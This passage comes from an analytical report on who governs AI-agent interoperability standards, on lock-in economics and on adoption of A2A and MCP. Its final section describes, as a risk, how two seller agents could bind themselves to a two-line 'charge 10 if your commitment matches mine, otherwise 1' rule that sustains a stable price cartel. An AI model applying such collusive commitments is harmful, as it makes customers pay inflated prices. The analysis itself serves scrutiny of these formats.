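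No company has more than one vote in any of these bodies, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft sit on all three and also sell the cloud services on which many agents run. David Nalley, the Amazon employee who chairs the board, set a stricter test in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), where he wrote that important agent technologies should not evolve "under the proprietary control of a few companies". A2A passes the "proprietary" part of that test because a dissatisfied company can take the text and start its own version. But that company would have to persuade everyone else to follow, so A2A does much less well at preventing control by a few companies.

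Anyone can watch the foundation's technical committee meetings, and all members can join its working groups, including those on identity and agentic commerce, though Platinum and Gold members chair them. Nalley says the foundation's neutral governance made it possible for OpenAI and Anthropic to build a shared extension of MCP. Rivals would probably have been slower to build on a format that one of them owned.

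So the foundation is reasonably neutral between large technology companies, but much less so between those companies and everyone else who will use the formats.

A rule change in 2026 made it easier for new projects to join the foundation. In *Catch Them Early*, Surtani (2026), the foundation's chief technology officer, explains that the old rules admitted only projects that had already succeeded. The new "Sandbox" stage is for projects that work but have few users. A Sandbox project needs a working implementation, a named maintainer, and either some outside interest or a good argument that it should exist. In return it gets "a home and a neutral flag, nothing more". Within twelve months it should apply for the next stage, which requires two unaffiliated organisations to use it in production and at least two to contribute code. If it doesn't, the committee discusses archiving it.

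As of December 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation hosts ten projects, and none is a format for a seller's promise to deliver. VCAP or PACT could apply to the foundation with working software.

### Who writes the payment formats

AP2 and Verifiable Intent went to the FIDO Alliance, which is best known for passkeys, a replacement for passwords. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that its payments working group would use both as starting points for standards for purchases by agents. Employees of Mastercard and Visa chair that group. A new group on agent authentication has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta.

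Google contributed AP2, helped Mastercard write Verifiable Intent, and supplies a chair and a vice-chair of the group that will decide how agents prove whom they act for. A chair cannot impose a result, but usually influences which proposals the group discusses first and when discussion ends. CVS Health, a pharmacy and health insurance company, is the only one of these companies whose main business is not technology or payments.

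FIDO's members do this work, and membership costs money. For FIDO's first login specifications, members promised not to assert their patents against one another's products. If the payment standards follow the same model, companies outside the alliance will have less protection from patent claims than members.

EMVCo maintains the specifications for chip cards and for many online card payments. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa own it, and each has two seats on its board of managers, according to EMVCo's *Organisation Structure*. Banks, merchants and technology companies can pay to become associates. When the scheme began in 2010, Finextra's *EMVCo seeks to broaden membership* reported annual fees of $12,500 for business associates and $25,000 for technical ones. EMVCo says that associates who serve as advisers may now vote on whether a final draft is ready for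 publication.

People disagree about how much this vote matters. CMSPI, a consultancy that advises merchants on payment costs, wrote in its *State of the Industry Report* (2025) that EMVCo may consult merchants and consumers, but that, as CMSPI understands it, the networks make the major decisions. CMSPI has an interest in this criticism because its clients would like lower card fees. Still, EMVCo's ownership is public, and nobody outside the six networks has a seat among its managers.

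On 1 September 2026, EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework for card payments by agents and invited comments until the end of the month. Its central idea is a shared service where sellers, banks and agents can look up what a customer has authorised and how much of the budget is left. This could close the gap in AP2 that lets a dishonest agent A place two 400-euro orders on a 500-euro budget. Whoever runs the service would also be able to see many companies' spending plans.

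The draft creates no new requirements for subscription merchants (Subscription Insider, *AI Agents Raise a New Question*, 2026). Payments consultant Eric Grover said that agreement among rival networks is "notoriously slow and highly political" (Digital Transactions, *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

The card networks that own EMVCo can apply more pressure than EMVCo can. In October 2015, card networks in the United States changed their rules so that a shop generally bore the loss from counterfeit-card fraud if the customer's card had a chip that the shop's terminal could not read. No law required shops to buy new terminals, but many did. Suppose the networks similarly made sellers bear the loss from a disputed agent purchase unless they had checked it against EMVCo's service. B's company could refuse to use the service, but it would then risk 400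 euros on every job like A's paid for by card.

Some payment companies are also working outside the standards bodies. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported in September that Ant International, a Singapore payments company with roots in China's Alipay, was working with Visa and Mastercard, the two largest card networks, to simplify agents' payments for platforms and marketplaces. *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in October that Meta and Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, were developing an open standard for dealings between people's personal agents and companies. Their partners are Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. In arrangements like these, the participants choose one another, and outsiders can usually comment only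 after the participants have settled the basic design.

### The internet and web standards bodies

The IETF has no members, charges no dues and does not normally vote. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals, though their employers often pay for their time. The group's chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus", which means the group has dealt with the serious objections, even if some people still disagree. Three companies therefore cannot carry a proposal simply by outvoting a fourth. But the process favours people who can spend years on mailing lists and travel to meetings, and small companies can rarely spare staff for that.

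Anyone can also post an Internet-Draft, which is why an individual draft has no official standing. Posting one takes an account and a correctly formatted document. The draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and its standard notice warns readers to cite it only as work in progress. To become a standard, it normally has to go through these steps:

1. A working group adopts the draft and takes over control of the text.
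2. The group revises it until the chairs find rough consensus.
3. The whole IETF community gets a last chance to object.
4. A steering group of experienced engineers approves it.
5. The editors publish it in the RFC series.

Individual drafts such as VCAP and PACT have not passed the first step towards becoming standards. Some published RFCs are not standards either. For example, RFC 9334, the source of the usual vocabulary for attestation, is informational.

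IETF participants have to disclose patents they know their employers hold on what they propose, but the employers do not have to license those patents for free.

The IETF's nearest work to agents' commitments is in its Web Bot Auth group, which is developing a way for automated programs to prove their identity cryptographically to the websites they visit (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). B's website could then check that a visiting program came from A's company. A second group, AIPREF, is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but not a way to enforce it. Neither group deals with promises between agents. Flanagan found less duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) than one might expect.

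The W3C writes standards for web pages and digital credentials. Its member organisations pay between a few thousand and tens of thousands of dollars a year, depending on their size and country. Members review finished standards and proposals for new working groups, and formal objections go through a further process before publication. The W3C's patent rules are stricter than the IETF's. Companies that join a working group must generally license the patents needed for its standard free of charge, unless they exclude specific ones early on. The W3C also hosts community groups that anyone can join for free, including one that works on agent protocols. These groups' reports are not W3C standards, although readers can easily mistake them for standards.

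### What governments can require

In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out principles for these systems. Both documents are guidance, which NIST cannot require private companies to follow.

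Its documents can still become compulsory for companies through federal contracts. US federal agencies must follow certain NIST standards on information security, and they often require their suppliers to follow them too. If B's company wanted to label images for a federal agency, the contract could require it to identify its agents in a particular way. B would probably then use the same method with A, since running two would cost more.

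The European Union can compel companies directly. Under its digital identity law, every member state must offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. About a year later, banks and many other private services that must strictly verify their users' identity will have to accept it. The European Commission's detailed rules require wallets to support credential formats written by the W3C and the International Organization for Standardization.

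McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that FIDO and WE BUILD, a European project that tests digital identity wallets, see these wallets as a foundation for trust in agents. A manager at A's company might one day use such a wallet to sign A's mandate. Using wallets this way would give the EU a strong influence over how agents prove identity and authority, but it would leave open what B owes A and what happens if B doesn't deliver.

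The EU's Digital Markets Act, its main interoperability law for large platforms, requires designated "gatekeepers" to open certain services to others. It forced Meta to let other messaging services exchange messages with WhatsApp. But Meta publishes the technical terms, and a rival must either accept them or show that its own method is equally secure. If the Commission used the act to open up a large company's agents, that company might similarly write the format that everyone else had to use. The services that the Commission can regulate under the act already include virtual assistants.

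China has a national programme of standards for what Chinese engineers call agent interconnection. Under Chinese law, some national standards are mandatory, mostly those for safety and security. Companies may ignore the rest, which are called recommended standards, unless a law or contract refers to them. Technical rules for connecting software are usually recommended standards, though the state can still favour products that follow them in its purchasing and funding. Chinese companies are also active in the American-led process. Huawei is a Gold member of the Agentic AI Foundation and uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to other companies' apps.

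### Power that needs no vote

Suppose B's company wants every A2A task to be able to include a deadline and an error limit. It can publish an extension for this without asking anyone. To make the extension official, the company has to follow the A2A Project's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance*. It first needs one A2A maintainer to sponsor the proposal, or the steering committee never votes on it. It then has to produce a production-quality implementation, gather evidence that others are interested, and win a majority on the committee.

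Even an official extension may not reach many programmers. Most of them build agents with ready-made software kits. The number of kits grew from one, for the Python language, to five by A2A's first anniversary, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. Each kit's maintainers decide whether to support an extension, and must leave it off unless the programmer turns it on. If all five kits are equally popular, only two support B's deadline field, and one in ten of their users turns it on, at most 4 per cent of agents will be able to process a deadline.

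This caution is reasonable because extensions that start automatically could break existing agents or open security holes. But it also means that what a standard includes by default matters much more than what it permits.

Tests work in a similar way. The A2A Project publishes a kit that checks whether an implementation follows the protocol. Where the specification is ambiguous, the people who write the tests must choose a reading, and developers tend to adopt it to pass. Conformance does not require support for extensions, so B could pass every test and still ignore A's deadline. If large customers began to require a pass before buying, the test writers would gain a good deal of influence without any change to A2A's charter.

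Companies with many users can also set a default by themselves. In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began to block AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Site owners could change the setting, but developers whose crawlers lost access had to deal with Cloudflare's rules. Cloudflare engineers also wrote much of the Web Bot Auth proposals. If Cloudflare decided to admit only agents that identify themselves with Web Bot Auth, developers would have a strong reason to adopt the format before the IETF finished it.

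### Who is missing

The lists of chairs and voting members contain no consumer organisation, trade union or association of small businesses. Several large retailers and merchants' service providers take part in at least one group, but nobody comparable represents the buyers who deal with those companies. Public bodies have joined the Agentic AI Foundation, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) mentions government agencies, national laboratories and universities. In the free tier, they can join discussions but not vote.

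This may help explain why the formats have developed unevenly. Card networks and technology companies need to know whether a customer authorised a payment, because they may have to bear the loss if not. AP2 covers that problem in detail, while remedies for buyers who receive bad work appear mainly in individual drafts. The gap may also have a cause unrelated to the writers' interests, since authority to pay is easier to standardise than the quality of labels, legal advice or hotel rooms. Both explanations are probably partly true, but a committee with more buyers would have had a reason to try the harder problem.

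The companies on A2A's committee mostly sell platforms to both buyers and sellers, so they have little reason to favour A over B. But they share an interest in avoiding liability. If B's server marks a task as completed and the labels are missing, a platform would rather leave A and B to settle it. The committee could therefore write formats that are quite fair between buyers and sellers but place most of the risk on them rather than on the platforms.

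#### The case for letting industry lead

People who build agents know which parts of a format fail in practice, and they can change it quickly. A2A reached version 1.0 less than a year after its launch. Companies also have to persuade others to adopt their formats, which gives them some incentive to listen to feedback. A government that picks a bad format can keep it in use through its own purchasing.

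The best-known example is from the history of the internet. In the 1980s, many governments supported Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of network protocols that official standards bodies developed. From 1990, the US government required federal agencies to ask for OSI products when they bought new networks. Users preferred TCP/IP, which already worked and came from the community around the IETF, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. If officials had chosen an agent format in early 2025, they could easily have made the same mistake, because A2A hardly existed then.

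#### The case against

TCP/IP is a weaker precedent than it appears, because the US government paid for its development and the IETF does not reserve seats for eight companies. The industry's record with agent standards is also mixed, since FIPA's communication language never spread widely.

The more serious worry is that a commitment format contains choices about who bears which risk. Unlike how to encode a date, whether B gets paid before or after the check is partly a question of fairness, which engineering skill does not settle. If checking a job costs 60 euros and a default makes buyers pay, a million such jobs move 60 million euros in costs from sellers to buyers. Buyers and sellers could adjust their prices to offset some of this, but a default that few people notice is easy to leave in place.

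Circular A-119, a directive from the White House budget office, offers a reasonable test for standards bodies. It tells federal agencies to prefer standards from private bodies that are open, balance the interests involved, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and seek consensus. The IETF does well on most of these points. A2A's committee is fairly open and seeks consensus, but its eight technology companies are hard to describe as a balance of interests. Reserving a few seats for buyers, small sellers and consumer groups, and paying for their time, would improve the balance and keep most of the advantages of industry leadership. A good time to add these seats would be when the committee's permanent arrangement is chosen.

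### When competition law can step in

Competitors who meet to agree on a standard can also agree to keep a rival out. The leading American case on this, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), concerned pipes that protect electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head made plastic pipes and wanted a private association of fire-safety experts and companies to approve them in its model electrical code. Many state and local governments routinely adopted that code as law.

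An expert panel supported the plastic pipe proposal, which then went to the association's annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipe, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied recruited 155 of them, and the steel interests together spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership, registration and attendance. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, it would have won by 390 to 164 without them.

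Allied had not broken any of the association's rules. It argued that the campaign was like lobbying a legislature, which American competition law largely protects, because governments would adopt the result. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was a private body whose members had financial interests in its decisions, and no voter had elected it. Indian Head kept its award of 3.8 million dollars, which the law tripled.

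A2A's rules make that tactic difficult, since each company on the committee has one vote however many people it brings. But the ruling applies more widely. Several of the companies that control A2A compete with firms that have no vote. If they rejected an extension to protect their own products, having followed the charter would not necessarily be a defence. A2A's extension rules appear to have been written with such complaints in mind. Under them, nobody has to implement an official extension, and anyone can develop a competing one.

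An earlier case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), shows that the danger extends beyond votes to the interpretation of a standard. An executive of a company that made safety devices for boilers was also vice-chair of a standards subcommittee. He and the subcommittee's chair helped draft a question to the society about its safety code. The chair then answered it on the society's behalf, in a way that made a rival's device look unsafe, and the company's sales staff showed the answer to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable. A maintainer who wrote a test that a competitor's agent was bound to fail could create a similar problem for the body that published the test.

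European law takes a comparable approach. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines normally treat a standard-setting agreement as harmless if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. A2A meets the last two conditions fairly easily. Whether it meets the first is debatable, because it has 262 contributing organisations but only eight votes.

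Competition law works best when a company can prove that rivals shut it out. It helps a small seller much less when nobody discussed that seller's needs, because a field missing from a format is usually not evidence of a conspiracy. Competition law is also slow. The Supreme Court decided *Allied Tube* about eight years after the vote on plastic pipes, and A2A has existed for less than two years.

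## Whether incompatible formats lock in

Slow courts would matter less if B's company could leave a format it disliked. Whether it can leave depends mostly on its customers, because a promise in a format A cannot read is of little use to A. Economists say a product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Network effects can produce lock-in, in which users stay with a format because moving alone would leave them worse off, even though they would all gain by moving together.

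### Why nobody wants to move first

Suppose 100 companies each use one of two commitment formats. The old format is worth 10 to a company. The new one is worth 13, perhaps because it has fields for a deadline and a remedy. A company also gains 8 times the share of companies it can deal with, and switching costs 2. Eighty companies use the old format, and each of them faces these payoffs:

- staying: 10 + 8 × 0.8 = 16.4
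- moving alone: 13 + 8 × 0.2 − 2 = 12.6
- moving together with all the others: 13 + 8 − 2 = 19

A company that moved to the new format alone would be 3.8 worse off, so it stays with the old one, although a joint move would be better for everyone. Even if the other 20 companies came over to the old format, the company would get only 18. Newcomers have no switching cost, but they would also choose the old format because it would give them 16.4, compared with 14.6 from the new one.

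If enough companies moved anyway, the rest would follow, because each remaining user gains by moving alone once the old format's share falls below about 56 per cent. But at that point the companies that moved first get only 14.5, and they don't get back to 16.4 until about 68 per cent of companies use the new format.

Economists worked out most of this in the 1980s. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) showed that expectations can decide which network grows large, because customers join the one they expect to be large. They also found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

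Farrell and Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) models when firms get stuck on an old standard. If every firm prefers the new standard and all of them know it, they all switch, because the first to move can count on the others to follow. They get stuck when each is unsure what the others want. Talking solves the problem if they all favour the switch, but can make a switch less likely if they disagree. Their *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) adds users who arrive over time. Early adopters of a new format then suffer most from incompatibility. Newcomers can also switch too readily and strand the users of the old format.

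Chance can also decide which format wins, as Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Suppose companies choose between formats X and Y one after another, in random order. Half of them value X 3 points more than Y, and the other half value Y 3 points more than X. Each earlier user of a format adds 0.5 to its value. Once either format leads by 7 users, its lead is worth 3.5 points, which is more than any company's 3-point preference, so every later company picks it. A format gains that lead after 49 choices on average, and X and Y are equally likely to win.

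### What a gateway has to carry

A gateway is software that translates between two formats. Suppose it carries a share g of the benefit of dealing with companies that use the other format. An old-format company then gets:

- from staying: 10 + 8(0.8 + 0.2g) = 16.4 + 1.6g
- from moving alone: 13 + 8(0.2 + 0.8g) − 2 = 12.6 + 6.4g

A gateway helps a company that moves more than one that stays, because most of the companies still use the old format. But a company gains by moving alone only if 4.8g exceeds 3.8, so the gateway's quality, g, must be above about 0.79. At g = 0.5, staying gives 17.2 and moving gives 15.8.

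### Translating a signed promise

For ordinary messages, a g of 0.79 seems achievable, because A can ask again if a gateway garbles B's description of its services. Translating a commitment well enough for A to rely on it is much harder.

Suppose B signs a contract under PACT, but A's software reads only VCAP, so a gateway translates the contract. If the gateway renames a field, B's signature no longer verifies, because A has a text that B never signed.

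Email has had trouble for years with signatures that break when an intermediary changes a message. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages, and a mailing list can break the signature by adding a footer. In April 2014, Yahoo asked other servers to reject messages from its users' addresses that failed authentication checks, and messages those users sent through mailing lists across the internet bounced. Engineers later designed a scheme called ARC, in which the list's server signs a statement of what it verified before it changed the message. The recipient then has to decide whether to trust the list's server.

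A commitment gateway could also sign its translations, but that would give A one more root of trust to rely on. If the translation were wrong, A might have a claim against the gateway's operator but not against B's company. The gateway could attach B's original, which might help A's lawyers later, but A's software still couldn't check the terms. B could instead sign both versions and state which prevails, as companies do with bilingual contracts. That works well, but B then has to support both formats and hardly needs the gateway.

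Translation can also change what counts as keeping the promise. If A lets PACT's two-day challenge window pass without objecting, a gateway could report this to A's VCAP software as a verifier's pass, even though nobody has checked any labels. If the gateway reports no result, the VCAP side keeps waiting for one. VCAP also has no field for B's 160-euro bond, so the translation would drop it.

Suppose that 5 of the 8 points come from finding, talking to and paying other companies, and 3 come from being able to hold them to their terms. A gateway that carried the first 5 points but none of the other 3 would have a g of 0.625, which is too low to make moving worthwhile.

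B might be unable to carry its history over to the new format. Its ratings from 200 finished jobs and its dispute record may be tied to a key or an account that the new format does not recognise, and customers who cannot see that history may demand a larger bond. If this loss costs B's company 3 on top of the 2 for switching, a joint move gives it 13 + 8 − 5 = 16. That is less than the 16.4 it has now, so it would oppose the move even if everyone else agreed. A testing firm could reissue its statement about B's accuracy in the new format, but a marketplace that attracts customers through its ratings has less reason to hand them over.

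### Whether cheap code changes this

AI models can now write much of the software that connects one format to another, so custom connections take less work. For a rough sense of scale, Rijo (2026) reports an estimate from advertising in *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*. Jochen Schlosser, the technology chief of the advertising company Adform, estimates that custom connections for deals with platforms that sell ad space take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard. If AI did nine-tenths of the work in both cases, the standard would save 20 to 30 days instead of 200 to 300, and incompatibility would be a much smaller nuisance.

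When code is cheap to write, companies can also support both formats more easily. In the example, a company that did so could reach everyone, using the new format with the 20 companies that have it and the old one with the rest. If adding the new format costs 2, the company would get 10 × 0.8 + 13 × 0.2 + 8 − 2 = 16.6, slightly more than if it kept only the old format.

| | Stay | Move alone | Support both |
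|---|---|---|---|
| No gateway, cost of 2 | 16.4 | 12.6 | 16.6 |
| No gateway, no cost | 16.4 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| Gateway with g = 0.625, cost of 2 | 17.4 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Gateway with g = 0.625, no cost | 17.4 | 18.6 | 18.6 |

Without a gateway, a company doesn't benefit from switching formats alone, even if switching is free, because it still loses most of its partners. It does benefit from supporting both formats, and if every company did so, they could all use the new format with one another. B would also sign each contract in the format its customer reads, and could keep its old ratings while it earned new ones.

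The table also shows how a mediocre gateway can do harm. When the cost is 2, the gateway makes staying more attractive than supporting both formats, which removes the easiest route to the better one. Farrell and Saloner similarly found in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (1992) that the availability of converters could leave users worse off overall, and that the only supplier of a technology may want to make conversion costly.

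How much AI lowers the cost depends on how much of it is programming. AI can write an adapter in an afternoon, but a company may still need a lawyer to read the new terms and an auditor to approve the new keys. Adapters also need upkeep. Translating directly between five formats takes 20 one-way adapters, and a change to any one format affects eight of them. A language model could read an unfamiliar contract without an adapter, but it could misread some contracts, and AP2, for one, requires sellers to check mandates in deterministic code.

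### What has happened to the formats so far

What happened to IBM's Agent Communication Protocol is much as Katz and Shapiro would have predicted for a small network. IBM launched it in the spring of 2025, only a few months before it merged into A2A, which had started with more than 50 partners (*MCP vs A2A in 2026*, 2026). IBM's BeeAI, a kit for building agents, now supports A2A. Few users had much to lose at that early stage, so the merger is weak evidence of what would happen between two established formats.

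New versions of A2A have also broken compatibility with earlier ones. Version 0.3, in July 2025, changed the address where agents publish their cards. Version 1.0, which the project froze on 12 March 2026, replaced the card's single address field with a list called `supportedInterfaces`, renamed the commands and changed the task state "completed" to "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED". If A's old software released money on receiving "completed", it would now wait forever. Ghumare warns in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* that nearly everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields.

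The project eased the break with version 0.3 by giving its software kits a mode that still handles that version. But the kits did not all reach version 1.0 at the same time. The JavaScript kit did so on 22 July, four months after the specification, and Ghumare advises programmers to plan for such gaps.

Some companies were slow to follow. In July, Lane (2026) reported in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* that a search of 22,341 web hosts had found 65 providers with an agent card. Fifteen still had it at the old address, where an up-to-date agent would not look. By September, a count from the same catalogue, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, listed 421 providers, 36 of them at the old address. The share at the old address had fallen from 23 to 9 per cent, mostly because so many new cards had appeared.

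Lane also concluded that only 10 of the 65 cards met version 1.0. That figure is doubtful, because the listed faults included using `supportedInterfaces`, which is the correct field in version 1.0. The test seems to have marked some cards down for following the new version, an example of the confusion a version break can cause.

MCP also broke compatibility with its earlier version on 28 July 2026. Previously, an agent had to start each connection with an introductory exchange, and the server could issue a session number that later requests had to include. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that each request now carries everything the server needs, so a company can spread requests over many machines without synchronizing their records.

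MCP's maintainers changed the format even though it had far more users than A2A. This suggests that users are not badly stuck with a particular version of a format. It is weaker evidence that they could switch to a rival's format, because no one would coordinate that move. Maintainers can move users to a new version fairly easily because they control both versions and the official SDKs.

#### Payments have not settled

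In shopping and payments, formats are still multiplying. AP2, Verifiable Intent and the Universal Commerce Protocol compete or overlap with OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. On 6 October 2026, Meta and Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, and the customer-service company Decagon launched a rival called PACT (unrelated to Sharma's draft). Both new protocols deal with whether a customer has allowed an agent to use an account. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) predicts that some of these formats will merge or fade. An analyst at the research firm Forrester called the situation a "land grab" in Branscombe's *The protocol proliferation problem* (2026).

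PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for a winner, since there probably won't be one. This is compatible with Arthur's theory, in which companies all end up with one format because each can use only one and the advantage of using a widely adopted format eventually outweighs their different preferences. A large shop can support four payment formats if each brings in enough customers, but a small labelling company would find that harder.

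Advertising looks worse off. Neither of its two rival agent formats, AAMP and AdCP, was yet in use at scale in September. The savings Schlosser expects from a shared standard give companies a good reason to want one, but companies unsure which format will survive also have a reason to wait. In Farrell and Saloner's model, this kind of uncertainty leaves firms stuck.

Companies may also be locked in by the services around a format rather than by the format itself. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, argues that whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions or sees the sessions tends to make the money. If most customers found a company's agent through one directory, the company could change formats in a week and still be unable to leave the directory.

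### How much people use each format

Lists of supporters are a poor guide to how much a format is used. The Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organisations behind A2A in April 2026, more than twice as many as the providers Lane found with a card in July. On 1 December the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, reported a more careful comparison, *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026), which used downloads, programming activity and GitHub stars (a kind of public bookmark) as of 19 November. The formats with the most announcements were often not the most used.

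Edwards found that developers had largely converged on A2A for communication and MCP for tools, while no format was clearly ahead in identity and delegation. Web Bot Auth had the most downloads of the identity efforts, but it shows only which agent is making a request, not whom it acts for or what it may do. Edwards runs two identity companies, so he has an interest in describing identity as unsettled, but the number of competing proposals supports that description.

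Most download figures come from two public registries from which programmers install software, npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The website veda.ng collected their counts for the 30 days to 9 August 2026:

| | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 198,046,096 | 328,225,460 |
| A2A | 803 | 13,974,727 |

The figure of 803 is close to useless because it is for a package called "a2a", and the project publishes its own JavaScript kit under a different name. The Python figures are a better comparison, and MCP leads in them by about 23 to 1. But registries count downloads, not users. A company whose test system reinstalls a kit 50 times a day adds 1,500 downloads a month, so about 9,300 such companies would account for all of A2A's Python downloads. Many other downloads happen only because a larger package includes the kit.

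A published card is closer to real use, since a company has to put it on its own site. veda.ng found none on 28 large consumer and business sites in August, although companies may run A2A privately, where an outside search wouldn't detect it. By mid-November, Lane (2026) was writing about 934 conformant cards in *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish*. That is many more than in the summer, though a wider search may explain part of the increase.

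Many of these cards do very little. Lane (2026) reports in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* that most companies in the series have a generic card with a single skill, provided by their documentation host. In *Scale AI And Labelbox Both Publish Docs A2A Cards*, Lane (2026) looked at three data-labelling companies and found documentation cards at two and none at the third, Snorkel AI. A documentation card could help agent A find the documentation, but probably not order 10,000 labels.

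According to a picture caption in Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The caption does not name the firms or define "use", so the figure deserves little weight, but it is consistent with the overall pattern of wide support and modest use.

A2A still has few enough deployments that a better format could displace it. Formats for sellers' promises have hardly any, since VCAP and PACT are only drafts.

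### What OSI and TCP/IP show

ARPANET, the US military research network that grew into the internet, changed formats all at once when it replaced its old protocol with TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. Its managers could order every site to move on the same day, and they had briefly blocked the old protocol in 1982 to show that they were serious. The network also had only a few hundred computers at the time.

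OSI had no such authority behind it. By the time OSI products were on sale, TCP/IP came free with a popular version of Unix, and a company that installed OSI alone could reach few others. The US government's purchasing rule was meant to move many users together, but it governed only what agencies bought. Many bought equipment that could run OSI and then ran TCP/IP on it. Gateways between OSI's mail system and internet mail also let people choose the internet and still exchange mail with OSI users.

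OSI's products were late, expensive and often incomplete, so it is hard to accept the view of some of its supporters that the better design lost because its rival was already in use. If an untested commitment format loses to a cruder one that has working software, the market will not necessarily have failed.

The internet's installed base later made it hard to upgrade. Its original addressing system, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers published a replacement, IPv6, in 1995, but devices using only one system cannot communicate directly with devices using only the other. Gateways that let many devices share one IPv4 address eased the shortage and so reduced the pressure to switch. Three decades later, only about half of Google's users reach it over IPv6.

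### Whether harmful lock-in is rare

Liebowitz and Margolis think economists have exaggerated the danger of lock-in. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they accept that early choices can last a long time. But they argue that lock-in is a real failure only if people knew of a better option and could have made a worthwhile switch to it. They found hardly any proven cases of this.

The standard example of lock-in was the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly beaten the faster Dvorak layout only because typists had already learned it. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis showed that much of the evidence for Dvorak's superiority came from tests connected with August Dvorak himself. A 1956 study for the US government found no advantage in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis make a similar point about Betamax, which people often describe as a better video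 format than VHS even though it lost. VHS tapes could hold a whole film at a time when Betamax tapes could not.

They also argue that lock-in creates an opportunity for profit. In the example with 100 companies, if the 80 users of the old format all moved together, they would gain 2.6 each and the 20 users of the new format would gain 6.4 each, or 336 in total. The owner of the new format could pay the first company 3.8 to move, the next slightly less, and so on until the old format's share fell to 56 per cent, after which the rest would move without payment. This would cost about 45, so an owner who could collect even a seventh of the gain would make a profit.

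Someone has to be able to profit from the move to another format, though. A2A is free for anyone to use, so no owner can charge for it, and the same would probably be true of an open format for commitments. A cloud company or card network might still pay for the move because it earns money elsewhere, but it would choose a format that suited its own business.

Incompatible formats do sometimes lock in and cause harm. In the 1850s, the Australian colonies of New South Wales and Victoria built railways with different gauges. Passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains at the border until 1962, even though the problem was well known. Settling who should pay to rebuild the track took most of a century.

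People could see and measure the rails, but B's reputation is a set of records that a marketplace keeps. A company that wanted to replace an established promise format would have to translate the contracts and transfer those records, and it would need the cooperation of the marketplaces that stood to lose customers.

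## How a format can help agents collude

Binding promises can help a buyer and a seller trust each other, but two sellers can also use them against their customers. Companies have more reason to worry about being stuck with a format if it also raises the prices they pay.

### A cartel in two lines

Suppose agent B and a rival seller's agent, D, offer the same service to 100 customers. The service costs nothing to provide, and prices are whole numbers up to 10. Each customer buys once, from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the customers equally if their prices match.

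If both sellers charge 10, each earns 500. But either could charge 9, win all the customers and earn 900, so an informal understanding won't last. Undercutting stops being profitable only when the price falls to 2, where each seller earns 100 and would still earn 100 by dropping to 1.

Now suppose both sellers bind themselves, in a format each can read, to this rule:

```
charge 10 if your commitment is the same as mine
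otherwise charge 1
```

If both sellers follow it, each earns 500. If D commits to anything else, B charges 1. D's best choice is then also 1, which earns 50, because D would sell nothing at a higher price and earn nothing at a price of 0. So neither seller gains by leaving, and the customers pay 1,000 in total instead of 200 or less. This is Tennenholtz's text-matching program with prices in place of cooperation and defection.

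Ordinary cartels depend on sellers meeting again, so that they can punish a cheat. With ten sellers, each would earn 100 a round at a price of 10, and a cheat could earn 900 once. The others would have to hold the price at 1 for about nine rounds to cancel the cheat's gain. With the two-line commitment, a cheat earns at most 10 even in the first round, so a cartel of ten is as stable as one of two.

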